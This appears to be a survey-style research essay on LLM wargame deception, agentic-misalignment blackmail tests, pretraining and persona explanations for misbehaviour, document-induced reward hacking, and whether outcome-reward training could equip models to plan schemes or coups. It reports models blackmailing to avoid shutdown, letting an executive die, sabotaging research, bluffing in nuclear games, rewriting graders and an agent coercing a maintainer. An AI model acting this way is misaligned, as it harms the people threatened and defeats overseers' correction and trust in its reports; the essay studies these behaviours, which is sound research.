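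GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, with nuclear use starting at 450 and full nuclear war at 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

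Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to anticipate the other's move. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

The models did more than repeat standard advice. They discussed each other's reputations and sometimes used their own to deceive. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once it moved to mid-level actions, 70% of the time it went further than it had signaled. The models' forecasts were also reasonably good in games without a deadline. On the scale that ended at 1,000, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

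Deadlines changed the results dramatically. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude noted that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behaviour, but expected at most a demonstration of nuclear force. GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. Gemini made similar mistakes in two other games.

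These forecasts relied on how GPT-5.2 had behaved earlier, when there was still time to recover, but the approaching deadline gave it a reason to behave differently. A good forecast had to account for why GPT-5.2 had held back. Under Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that adapts to change must have this kind of causal knowledge. The models could often identify the relevant difference, but they did not give it enough weight.

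At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its actions more extreme.

Payne argues that the models were not simply matching the game to Cold War texts, because the three behaved very differently in the same scenarios and their styles did not depend on which superpower they played. They also used nuclear weapons far more readily than any Cold War leader did. These differences make it unlikely that they were copying one historical script. But each model could have combined what it had read in a different way, and Payne himself suggests that strategists' writings about usable nuclear weapons may have influenced them. Their departure from history is evidence that they recombined existing texts, but it does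 not prove that their predictions were accurate.

The games cannot show that the models' strategies would work in a real crisis. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Payne treats Claude's victories as support for Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage, but the rules gave that side an advantage automatically.

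The opponents were also language models, trained on similar text. A bluff that fools one of them may not fool a government, and leaders who fear for their own cities may respond differently. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's study also had only 21 games, and the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other details.

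Running more games would give better estimates of how often each model wins under Payne's rules, but it would not make the rules more realistic. To make them more realistic, a designer would have to know how real leaders respond when a nuclear rival uses its weapons, and there are no cases to learn from.

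## Do models act out schemes they have read about?

A model may be able to plan and carry out a scheme without having a *disposition* to do so, which is a tendency to choose that kind of action when the opportunity arises. Most people could steal from a friend's house, but they have no disposition to do it. In Payne's nuclear games, the instructions made each model the leader of a superpower in a crisis, so its aggression is weak evidence of how it would behave unasked.

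Pretraining blurs this distinction, because a model that has read about schemes also tends to write them. This matters more once developers connect the model to tools such as an e-mail account, because a sentence that continues a story can then also be a threat that somebody receives.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the e-mail of Summit Bridge, a fictional company. According to Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, messages indicated that the company was going to shut the model down and suggested that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible for the shutdown, was having an affair. The model's instructions were to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair.

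Researchers ran tests of this kind on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) lists blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers argued that the behavior was too consistent across developers to be a quirk of one company's methods. The consistency could come from web text that all these models were trained on, but a simpler explanation could be that they were all given the same leading scenario.

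The scenario was very artificial. The threat and the means of countering it arrived in the same inbox, and the researchers acknowledged forcing the models to choose between failure and harm. In a variant they called "extremely contrived", most models cancelled an emergency alert and let the executive die. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) points out that 96% is not a real-world rate and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in actual use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said the exercise was meant to produce results visceral enough to affect policymakers. A test designed for that can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

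### Anthropic's diagnosis

In May 2026 Anthropic said it had traced the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post that Palat quotes. It added that its post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

Nobody has tested this diagnosis by pretraining Claude again without the suspect text. The supporting evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, training in other skills might have encouraged it, or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favoured the third because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, whereas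 the blackmail test gave the model an e-mail account.

Several results supported their view. When they put a smaller model through a reduced version of post-training, its rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so post-training did not seem to be the source of the misbehaviour. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", as if the safety training had attached to a character called Claude. They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, yet the model misbehaved significantly less in the staged tests than a model that had not been trained on the stories.

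These results make pretraining a likely source of the blackmail, but they don't show which part of the training text was responsible. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Training on stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. The training text also contains many human blackmailers, and a model could have learned from them how a cornered character behaves.

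A separate Anthropic experiment gives some support to this alternative, because it links the blackmail to desperation, which literature depicts far more often in people than in computers. According to the technology news site IT Brief, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The rate rose when researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of desperation and fell when they strengthened its representation of calm.

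### Changing what a model reads

To test whether text about AI affects a model's choices, researchers have to vary that text and keep the rest of training the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material.

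Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with passages about malevolent machines such as HAL 9000. The filter removed about 9% of the web text. They trained two more models on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems misbehaving when the stakes were high, and the other's described AI systems behaving well. They later trained further versions that used the synthetic documents only near the end of training.

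To measure disposition, they wrote 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The second answer is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. The synthetic documents covered scenarios similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions were held out, so no documents were written to match them.

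The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The last column shows this share after post-training, with the model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
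| Misbehaving AI added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Training on text about well-behaved AI cut misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and the effect was almost as large on the held-out questions. After post-training, and without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on this text still gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text (13% compared with 35%).

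The rise in misaligned answers is harder to interpret. Random guessing would pick the misaligned option half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% only brings the model to chance. Strong preferences on individual questions could cancel out to an average near 50%, but that average is poor evidence of a readiness to scheme. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI at the very end provides better evidence. About 500 million tokens of such text raised its rate of misaligned answers to 74%, well above chance, and post-training did not bring the rate down to the ordinary model's level.

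Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. But they trained only one model per condition, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed to the result.

They also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. It worked much less well than documents that directly described how AIs behave. Much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and these stories usually involved situations unlike the high-stakes ones in the questions. The weak effect of fiction counts against explanations that blame science fiction, although a larger model might learn more from a story than these small ones did.

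Choosing an answer is also much easier than acting on it. Tice and colleagues say their results measure "propensities rather than execution", and their models were too weak to use tools over a long task. Another reason for caution is that when Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed post-training examples they predicted would cause misalignment, in *Alignment Forecasting*, the models usually did better on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

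*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, came closer to testing whether models act on what they read. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the test that grades a program. Hu and colleagues trained models on documents that said Claude often does this but contained no demonstrations of it. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, while documents claiming the opposite lowered it to 3.5%. One of the other models showed no increase.

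After minimal further training, a model trained on the first set of documents successfully replaced the code that graded it in 0.03% of cases. The comparison models never did. More realistic post-training removed this behaviour, though milder effects sometimes remained. Training on a description can therefore change what a model does as well as what it answers, but the changes here were small.

### Advice, principles and stories

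Kutasov and colleagues worked with much more capable models that could use tools. They used three staged tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

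Next they tried examples of advice, in which a user, not the AI, faced a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to achieve something worthwhile, and the assistant talked it through. Three million tokens of advice worked as well in the staged tests as 85 million tokens of the close imitations. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%.

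A separate automated audit looked for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. Training on close imitations of the staged tests did not improve the audit results, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same problem. Its training included close imitations and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic's shorter public account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on blackmail. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on close imitations, so its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

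Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this text was about blackmail. Models that began with constitutional training also did better on the audit and stayed ahead through later reward training aimed at harmlessness. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about undramatic events, such as a difficult conversation, and the researchers do not know which feature of the stories helped.

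The training did not fully replace the model's earlier habits. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their audits cannot rule out situations in which a model would take catastrophic action on its own.

All of these interventions were meant to make models behave better. Kutasov and colleagues did not run a much more direct test of Anthropic's diagnosis, which would be to train a well-behaved model on stories about evil AIs and see whether it began to blackmail people.

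### Playing a part or pursuing a goal

An inbox that contains both a secret affair and a plan to shut down an AI resembles the opening of a thriller. Kutasov and colleagues themselves think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. If so, the tests may show more about how models continue thrillers than how they behave in an office.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a way to think about this. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly describes the usual assistant as a blend of voices from the pretraining text, only lightly anchored by post-training. In simplified form, the chance of blackmail is

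P(blackmail | context) = Σ P(c | context) · P(blackmail | c, context),

where the sum runs over every character c that the model might simulate. Suppose a staged drama gives a ruthless character a probability of 20%, and that character blackmails 90% of the time. A decent character takes up the other 80% and blackmails 5% of the time. The overall rate is 0.18 + 0.04, or 22%. If a duller setting reduces the ruthless character's share to 2%, the rate drops to about 7%, even though neither character has changed.

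Marks and colleagues give an example of a character taken from text about AI. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Nothing in its post-training would plausibly have encouraged that goal, so the model almost certainly got it from something it had read. However, the model only repeated the premise of a scheme. It then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer and did nothing to advance the scheme.

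A threat can do harm even if the model is role-playing. The Next Web observes that it makes little difference to the threatened executive whether the model really wanted to survive or was completing a familiar pattern. The distinction does affect how widely we should expect the behaviour, because a model that is continuing a drama needs a dramatic situation to start from.

One way to check for role-play is to tell the model that the situation is real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that doing this did not clearly change the blackmail rate of a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6. This is only weak evidence against role-play. The model had rarely suggested that it was being tested, so there was little suspicion to remove, and a model can follow the conventions of a story without classifying it as a test.

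Blackmail could also result from ordinary reasoning towards an assigned goal. In one run that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model's goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that being decommissioned would stop it from doing so, acknowledged that using the affair might count as blackmail, and decided to use it anyway. Such reasoning requires a goal, an obstacle and some knowledge of how people respond to threats, but the model needn't have read stories about evil machines.

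The Qwen experiment suggests that a model does not need an assigned goal to resort to blackmail. With no goal, the model blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs. An instruction to put results above ethics raised this to 23 of 60, but that instruction comes close to permitting blackmail. With the three other goals the researchers tried, the model blackmailed in only 19 of 180 runs. Reasoning towards a goal also does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name, since changing the name did not change what sabotage would achieve.

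The most plausible account combines these explanations. The scenario gave the models a reason to blackmail and an easy way to do it, and pretraining had taught them about characters who would take the opportunity. Safety training had not reliably prevented them from acting like those characters when they had tools. Researchers still don't know how much of this behavior came from fiction about AI rather than from fiction and reporting about people.

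### From one message to a long plan

The experiments by Tice and Hu show that text alone can shift a model towards misbehaviour. Neither produced a model that looked for opportunities to scheme or kept a plan going over time. The blackmail tests did not require this either, because the model only had to send one message, and the emails in its inbox had already given it the secret, the victim and the motive. It did not have to recruit anyone, wait for the right moment or hide its intentions for weeks.

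A long plan gives a model many chances to stop. If a model chooses to continue a scheme 96% of the time at each of 20 decisions, it will continue through all of them only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44). If it continues 79% of the time at each decision, the chance is less than 1%. These figures treat the decisions as independent, which they are not. A model that has already written several steps of a scheme may be more likely to write the next, just as the models in the addition test made more errors after seeing earlier ones. But a long plan also consists largely of routine work that stories leave out, such as processing invoices, and after a week of this work the context may no longer resemble the stories the model has read. A rate measured from a single message does not show which effect would be stronger.

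Later tests have used more complex scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which newer models secretly changed code or helped a user conceal fraud. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, and ran each one only 20 times per model. They could not rule out that models recognised they were being tested, and found it hard to tell why a model acted as it did.

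Lynch and colleagues also mention a case of attempted coercion by an autonomous AI agent outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintained open-source software rejected the agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Like the attempts in staged companies, this was a short response to a single setback, with no sign of a long plan behind it.

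## What does training on success and failure add to imitation?

After pretraining on text, developers trained most of the leading models described so far with outcome reward, which strengthens whatever a model did before it succeeded. This selects on outcomes, so it might bring back the limit that stops natural selection from preparing organisms for an event that happens only once.

### How outcome reward works

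*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a mathematics problem and writes several complete solutions, often eight. A simple program, the verifier, compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the updated model makes the next attempts.

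GRPO, a common method, scores each solution against the others written for the same problem. Suppose a right solution gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right solution scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. (GRPO also rescales these scores without changing their signs.) Every token in a solution gets that solution's score, so training makes a pointless detour in a correct solution more likely, along with the step that made it correct.

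If all eight solutions fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that adding easier problems can get training started when this keeps happening. Without easier problems, progress is slow even on problems the model can occasionally solve. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will include a success only 0.8% of the time.

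The limit on blind selection does apply to outcome reward, because nobody can run the same coup eight times and strengthen whatever worked. But natural selection works on random mutations, whereas outcome reward works on attempts by a model trained on a great deal of text about how people solve problems.

### Counting the bits

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information a model can gain from imitation and from training on success and failure. A model typically chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so each token could provide up to about 16 bits. Because much of text is predictable, Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

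An attempt that can only succeed or fail provides at most 1 bit of information, however long it is. DeepSeek's first R1 model wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Ord concluded that reward training on such problems provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. He guessed that an attempt at a long task with tools takes about a million tokens, which would mean less than 1 bit per million. By these figures, pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reward on contest problems, and at least 3 million times as much as reward on long tasks.

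Ord warns that these are upper limits, so a model may learn less from either source. Partial credit could provide more than 1 bit per attempt. Much of the information in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Byrnes makes a similar comparison in *Foom & Doom 2*, using an example that he admits is partly invented. He imagines asking a model for a difficult proof at each stage of its training. The bits in the last column are log₂ of the ratio of the new chance of success to the old one.

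| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Training on ratings from people or AI systems | 1% | 3.3 |
| Outcome reward | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining contributes about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes's starting figure is probably too high, which makes pretraining look less important than it is. A model picking at random from 100,000 tokens has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing one particular ten-token text, and difficult proofs are much longer.

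But the share of bits is a poor guide to usefulness. After pretraining alone, an actor with one attempt would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The last 8 bits raise that chance to nearly one in three.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Training on reward can achieve a lot with few bits of information because all of them are about success. A model that learns to predict a heist story learns mostly about names, scenery and phrasing, which have no effect on whether a theft would work. A reward carries information about these details only if they affect the result.

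In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem in each of about 20 rounds. Those 1.2 million attempts could provide at most 1.2 million bits of information. By Ord's estimate, pretraining offers that much in 400,000 tokens, or about three novels. Yet with GRPO, the share of test problems that the model solved on a single try rose from 64.5% to 77.5%. Chen and colleagues think that part of the gain from short reward training comes from presenting answers in the form the verifier expects, rather than from better mathematics.

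This efficiency depends on starting with a capable model. A model with a 0.1% chance of success needs about 1,000 attempts on average to succeed once, which is feasible. With a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰, it would almost certainly never succeed and so never receive a reward. Reward also provides far too few bits to teach a model English from scratch. To give the model enough ability to start with, developers often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model imitates text that resembles the tasks they plan to reward.

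Large amounts of reward training also require a lot of computing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare reward training with letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Raising a score on AIME problems from 20% to 80% took either about 100 times as much computing while the model was answering or about 10,000 times as much reward training. In November 2025, he predicted that after another tenfold or hundredfold increase in reward training, further gains would no longer come from relatively little computing. Models have improved quickly since then, but developers rarely publish how much reward training they use, so his prediction is hard to check.

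### Does reward create abilities or draw them out?

Researchers disagree about whether reward teaches a model anything new. To test this, they often give a model many tries at each problem and count the problem as solved if any try succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its tries. After reward training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 tries, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4% for each), while the trained model would still solve only one.

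Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models did better on a single try in mathematics, programming and problems with images, but the base models they were trained from overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 tries. In another experiment, reward training raised success on a single try from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries.

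A model with hundreds of tries might reach some right answers by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it had rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training with reward makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. In their experiments, reward did not add new abilities, but imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model did. A model trained this way solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries.

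Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much of the benefit of reward training without further training. Their program has a base model write part of a solution, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions and tends to keep the more probable one. After many revisions, it moves on to the next part. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised one base model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reward training. The method never checks an answer, so the improvement came entirely from the base model's probabilities. It requires generating about nine times as many tokens.

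Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied what changes inside the model. They sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into a few types and found a way to push a base model's internal activity towards each type. The base model wrote the solutions itself, but when its next token differed from the reasoning model's choice, they pushed it towards the type of reasoning that the reasoning model was using at that point.

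For four models trained with reward, this technique closed an average of about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. In the largest pair, it raised the base model's score on school mathematics problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. For four models that had imitated a stronger model, it closed only about 11% of the gap. The results suggest that reward mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while imitation can give it new ones. Venhoff and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they acknowledge that weaknesses in their technique may partly explain the 11% figure.

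Learning when to use a method can still be very valuable. The models that calculated the right button in the slot-machine test and then pressed another had the method but did not act on it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a similar gap in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A small base model could write every pattern of arithmetic but very rarely used certain patterns in the puzzles that needed them. Reward training taught it to use even a pattern the researchers had removed from the training puzzles.

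### Problems that were out of reach

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that reward can create an ability, in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented the puzzles and the notation for the solutions, so the model could not have read the answers. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 tries, but after reward training it solved every test puzzle.

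Rewarding only complete solutions did not work, because the model produced none. Sun and colleagues instead began by giving partial credit for each test that a solution passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions, a method that resembles the shaping Skinner described. For about 450 training steps, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit did not help, and the model never found a complete solution.

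ProRL, a 2025 method that continues reward training for much longer than usual, provides similar evidence. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that ProRL's developers argue it makes some problems solvable that the base model could not solve in many tries. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the results as mixed, because performance kept improving on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

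Chen and colleagues explain why new abilities may be hard to see in Yue's results. They found that some problems a base model had failed to solve in 256 tries became solvable during ordinary reward training. But a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Much of the training went to problems the model could already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem cannot make it more solvable by this measure, but it does make the solutions less varied.

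When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, it solved more problems within 256 tries than the base model did on two difficult tests. Unlike GRPO, their procedure lowers the probability of failed solutions even when there are no successes to compare them with. A refined version did no worse than the base model on any of four tests, but its only large gain was on the AIME, where its score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that, with 512 tries at programming problems, a model trained with GRPO did worse than its base model, while one trained mainly to suppress failures did better.

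The effect of reward also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reward to a model partway through pretraining, and the model then solved more problems both on a single try and within 32 tries. When the same model first imitated worked solutions, reward mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Qu (2026) proposes in *Primitives and Paths* that both camps are right, but about different models. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions, reward makes them more frequent. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them successfully, reward may teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs more imitation first. In experiments with three small models, Qu found that a model could perform every step reliably and still gain nothing from reward, because it never put the steps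 together. A modest number of worked examples was enough for reward training to start working.

This account fits most of the evidence, though the direct tests of it used artificial tasks. It also has some theoretical support. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, training on outcome reward alone can take exponentially many attempts to improve much on the base model.

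For someone with only one attempt, it hardly matters whether training gave the model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose a base model produces a workable plan once in 10,000 tries, and reward raises that to one in two. Yue and colleagues would say that reward had only drawn out an existing ability, but the person would go from almost certain failure to an even chance of success. Their results show that reward improves success on a single try. The loss of variety could still be harmful if the situation called for one of the unusual plans that training had made less likely.

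### From rewarded tasks to unrewarded ones

Developers reward models for solving mathematics problems, writing programs and completing tasks with tools, but not for staging coups. Any improvement this training brings to planning a coup therefore has to transfer from other tasks. Natural selection produced animals that can learn about foods their ancestors never ate. Similarly, rewarding success on thousands of different problems may strengthen general habits, such as checking one's work, that also help with problems the model was never rewarded for solving.

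Ord doubts that reward produces such general abilities. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used reward to train programs that played Atari video games far better than people. It hoped that skill at one game would help with others, but training on one usually made it harder to learn another. Its superhuman Go program could not have beaten a child at noughts and crosses. Pretraining covers almost every subject people write about, while reward covers only the tasks developers choose. Ord therefore expected later models to improve greatly on rewarded tasks and less on others.

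The Atari and Go programs had to learn everything from reward, whereas a language model starts with broad knowledge from pretraining. Transfer is therefore more plausible, because the model may already have the relevant skills and need only a small change to use them. But rewarding a model for mathematics still gives it no direct information about whether an officer is loyal. Pretraining may seem to generalise widely largely because its text covers so many subjects, and reward training covers far fewer.

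Karan and Du measured transfer by testing three models trained with reward on mathematics alone on 164 short programming problems. They also tested the same models without the reward training, using a simple setting that makes a model favour its more probable tokens.

| Model | Before reward training | Favouring probable tokens, no training | After reward for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
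| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9% | 52.4% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3% | 58.5% | 13.4% |

The two Qwen models became much better at programming after being rewarded for mathematics, but nearly all of that improvement was available without training, by changing how the models picked their tokens. The third model got worse at programming. On 198 difficult science questions, all three reward-trained models scored about 5 to 7 percentage points higher than the untrained models did with that change. This is better evidence of transfer, but the difference is only 9 to 13 questions.

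Sun and colleagues tested transfer between more closely related tasks. They rewarded a model for writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. The model then succeeded on 50% to 75% of slightly harder versions, but on fewer than 10% of the hardest ones. It also succeeded 60% to 70% of the time on tasks that combined two features it had practised only separately, such as a moving container and gravity. Before training, it had almost never succeeded on these combined tasks. It still failed almost every time on tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

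They also found that similar difficulty does not guarantee transfer. Practice on pattern-recognition puzzles prepared a model for a harder family of pattern puzzles, but practice on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that results from other studies are also mixed. In controlled experiments, reward training on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than imitating worked solutions did. But the written reasoning that models learn through reward helped much less with general questions than with problems that have checkable answers.

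If these results carry over to larger models, reward should help most with the parts of a scheme that resemble rewarded tasks. An attack on a computer network consists largely of writing code, running it and interpreting the results, which developers routinely reward. A coup also involves scheduling and keeping track of many details, and rewarded habits could help with those. Judging whether a colonel is bluffing has no close equivalent among problems with checkable answers. However, Karan and Du, and Sun and colleagues, used models with at most 7 billion parameters and narrow training. Leading models are rewarded on a much wider range of tasks, so what they learn could transfer considerably better.

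### Proofs that nobody has written

Suppose someone asks a model to prove a conjecture that no mathematician has proved. The model cannot copy a proof from its training text, and nobody can have rewarded it for proving the conjecture before.

A success would be strong evidence that a model trained on human text can do more than repeat solutions people have already written down. It would not show how much of the success came from imitation and how much from reward. In a similar but smaller case, the model that learned Manufactoria solved test puzzles whose answers nobody had published, although it had practised on others of the same kind.

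Such a proof would be the first of its kind, but finding it would not be a one-off outcome, because the model could make many attempts. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A failed attempt uses time and computing power but does not make the theorem harder to prove. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding one within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000, whereas a plotter whose plan has the same 0.1% chance can try it only once.

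Checking also makes very long proofs possible. If a model wrote each line of an 80,000-line proof correctly 99.99% of the time, the chance that its first draft had no errors would be about 1 in 3,000, but the draft would contain only eight errors on average. A checker can find them, and the model can correct them before anyone relies on the proof. The model can also keep each part that passes and build on it, like the learner in the earlier example who found a 20-step plan by retrying one step at a time.

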